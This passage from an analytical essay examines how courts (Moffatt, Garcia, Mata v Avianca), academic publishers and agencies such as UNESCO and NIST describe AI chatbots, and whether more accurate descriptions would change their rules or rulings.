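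The tribunal had little information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT's release, so it may not have been a language model. A full technical description would have made no difference, because the airline had put the system on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Believing that the chatbot had a mind would also have done little to help Air Canada's case, since companies are responsible for what their human employees tell customers too.

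In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia, one of the parents who later testified to the Senate, sued Google and the company behind Character.AI after her son's suicide. The companies asked a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, partly because they argued that a chatbot's output is speech that its users have a constitutional right to receive. In May 2025 Conway declined to hold that the output is speech at that early stage, writing that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed.

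Conway's phrase resembles the stochastic-parrots account, and it leaves out what people contribute. A company's employees shape a chatbot's replies when they train it, write its instructions and choose its filters. A fuller description could have helped the companies, because American courts treat some editorial choices as protected speech. It could equally have helped Garcia, who was suing over a product's design and could have argued that the same choices were design decisions. A different description might therefore have changed Conway's reasoning, but it is unclear whether it would have changed the result. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no higher court ruled on the question.

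In *Mata v Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He testified that he had believed it "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". Someone who holds the database theory could easily make this mistake. A better understanding of ChatGPT would probably have prevented it, but might not have spared Schwartz and a colleague their $5,000 penalty, because the judge relied heavily on how they had behaved after the other side reported that it couldn't find the cases.

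Other courts responded with orders about disclosing AI use or certifying filings. Lin notes that some of these orders regulate "AI use" in general instead of the specific risk of invented sources. Under such a vague order, a lawyer who used AI only to correct grammar might have to file a disclosure, while one who copied a false citation from someone else's old brief might not. An order to confirm that every cited case exists would cover both situations properly, and a court could write it without a theory of AI.

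### What journals tell authors

Academic publishers also have to describe AI tools when they make rules about them. Lin examines the policies of the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science and the American Psychological Association, as they stood in April 2026. Lin supports the policies' emphasis on disclosure, checking citations and confidentiality, but argues that the publishers' reasons often repeat folk theories.

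An inaccurate sentence in a policy might come from a misconception, or the drafter might have left something out to keep it short. The drafter's qualifications are one clue, and another is whether the rule would need to change if the sentence were corrected.

SAGE warns that some models "might only have been trained on data up to a specific year" and may therefore have gaps in their knowledge. APS writes that some are trained only on older content "and therefore present an incomplete picture". Lin criticises both for treating the training date as if it determined what the deployed system can find out. The criticism is fair to the APS sentence, because a product trained on older content may still search current papers. SAGE's sentence is true but does not mention search. A corrected warning might read, "A system without search may miss recent work, and a system with search may misreport it."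 The rule would not change, since authors would still have to check the original papers. With the APS wording, however, an author whose chatbot does search may think the warning no longer applies.

SAGE and APS also state, without qualification, that generative AI tools are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This is hard to read as shorthand for a more accurate claim. If "replicate" means following the same process as a person, the statement may be true, but it then has little bearing on the quality of the work. If it means producing comparable results, the statement is false in at least some fields, since AI systems have improved on the best known solutions to mathematical problems. Lin recommends asking which tasks a policy is concerned with and how reliably a particular system does them.

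Correcting that sentence would not affect a disclosure rule, because journals can ask authors to acknowledge help from a capable machine just as they can for help from a brilliant colleague. The correction would matter if an editor had banned AI from some task solely because it can't think critically. That ban would lose its justification once a system did the task well, but a ban based on confidentiality or accountability for mistakes would not.

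Lin is less persuasive about the APA. The APA warns that the organisation running a generative AI tool "will likely have access to" what people enter, which Lin considers a confusion between different kinds of memory. But the warning is about a company's access to text, not what the model remembers, and "likely" is reasonable for ordinary commercial chatbots, which usually keep logs. The warning is a simplification because it fails for a model that runs entirely on a researcher's own computer. Even a simplification can produce a bad rule, and an editor who relied on this one might forbid a reviewer to use a local model that sends the manuscript nowhere.

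Better-worded journal policies may achieve little if authors ignore them. Lin cites a 2026 analysis by He and Bu, in which about 70 per cent of journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing continued to rise, and He and Bu detected no difference in its frequency between journals with and without policies. Authors rarely disclosed using AI.

The policies required authors to disclose AI use, not to reduce it, so the similar rates of AI-assisted writing don't prove that the policies failed. The lack of disclosure is much stronger evidence that they did. The comparison also can't isolate a policy's effect, because journals that were already receiving more AI-assisted papers may have adopted policies sooner. The analysis did not test whether a policy that described language models more accurately would work better. Even under such a policy, authors would have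 a reason not to disclose AI use if they feared that editors would think less of their papers.

### Guidance that names the parts

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, publishes guidance on generative AI. A 2025 study that Lin cites found that the guidance uses metaphors that personify models to explain how they behave. Such language is hard to avoid. Even researchers write about "memorization". Lemley and Cooper use it as a technical term but call it an unfortunate choice because it sounds like a student preparing for an exam.

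A metaphor in a document is therefore weak evidence that its writers believe models are like people, and even weaker evidence that a school would adopt a different rule without the metaphor. In Inie and Druga's experiment, human-like descriptions did not increase trust overall. Personification is most likely to cause trouble where it hides someone's responsibility. "The model decided to refuse" leaves out the company that trained it to refuse, and a teacher who reads only that may not realise there is anyone to complain to.

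The US standards agency NIST took a more technical approach in its 2024 generative AI profile, a voluntary guide to managing risks. According to Lin, it distinguishes pretrained, adapted and deployed systems. It also calls on organisations to document fine-tuning and retrieval and to keep monitoring systems after release.

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a passenger the wrong refund terms. The error could come from old text in the model's training data, an outdated page that the software retrieved, or a badly written instruction from an employee. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not help the airline fix any of these. With records of each part of the system, the airline could find the cause and, if it was the page or the instruction, correct it without retraining the model. The records would mainly help future passengers, because under the reasoning in *Moffatt* the airline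 would owe this passenger compensation whatever the cause.

NIST calls invented answers "confabulation" and notes an objection that "hallucination" makes these systems sound human, although psychiatrists use "confabulation" for something that people do. The choice of word makes no difference to how well the airline could fix its chatbot. The list of parts to check would help, but organisations are free to ignore it, and Lin cites no measurements of whether those that follow the profile have fewer failures.
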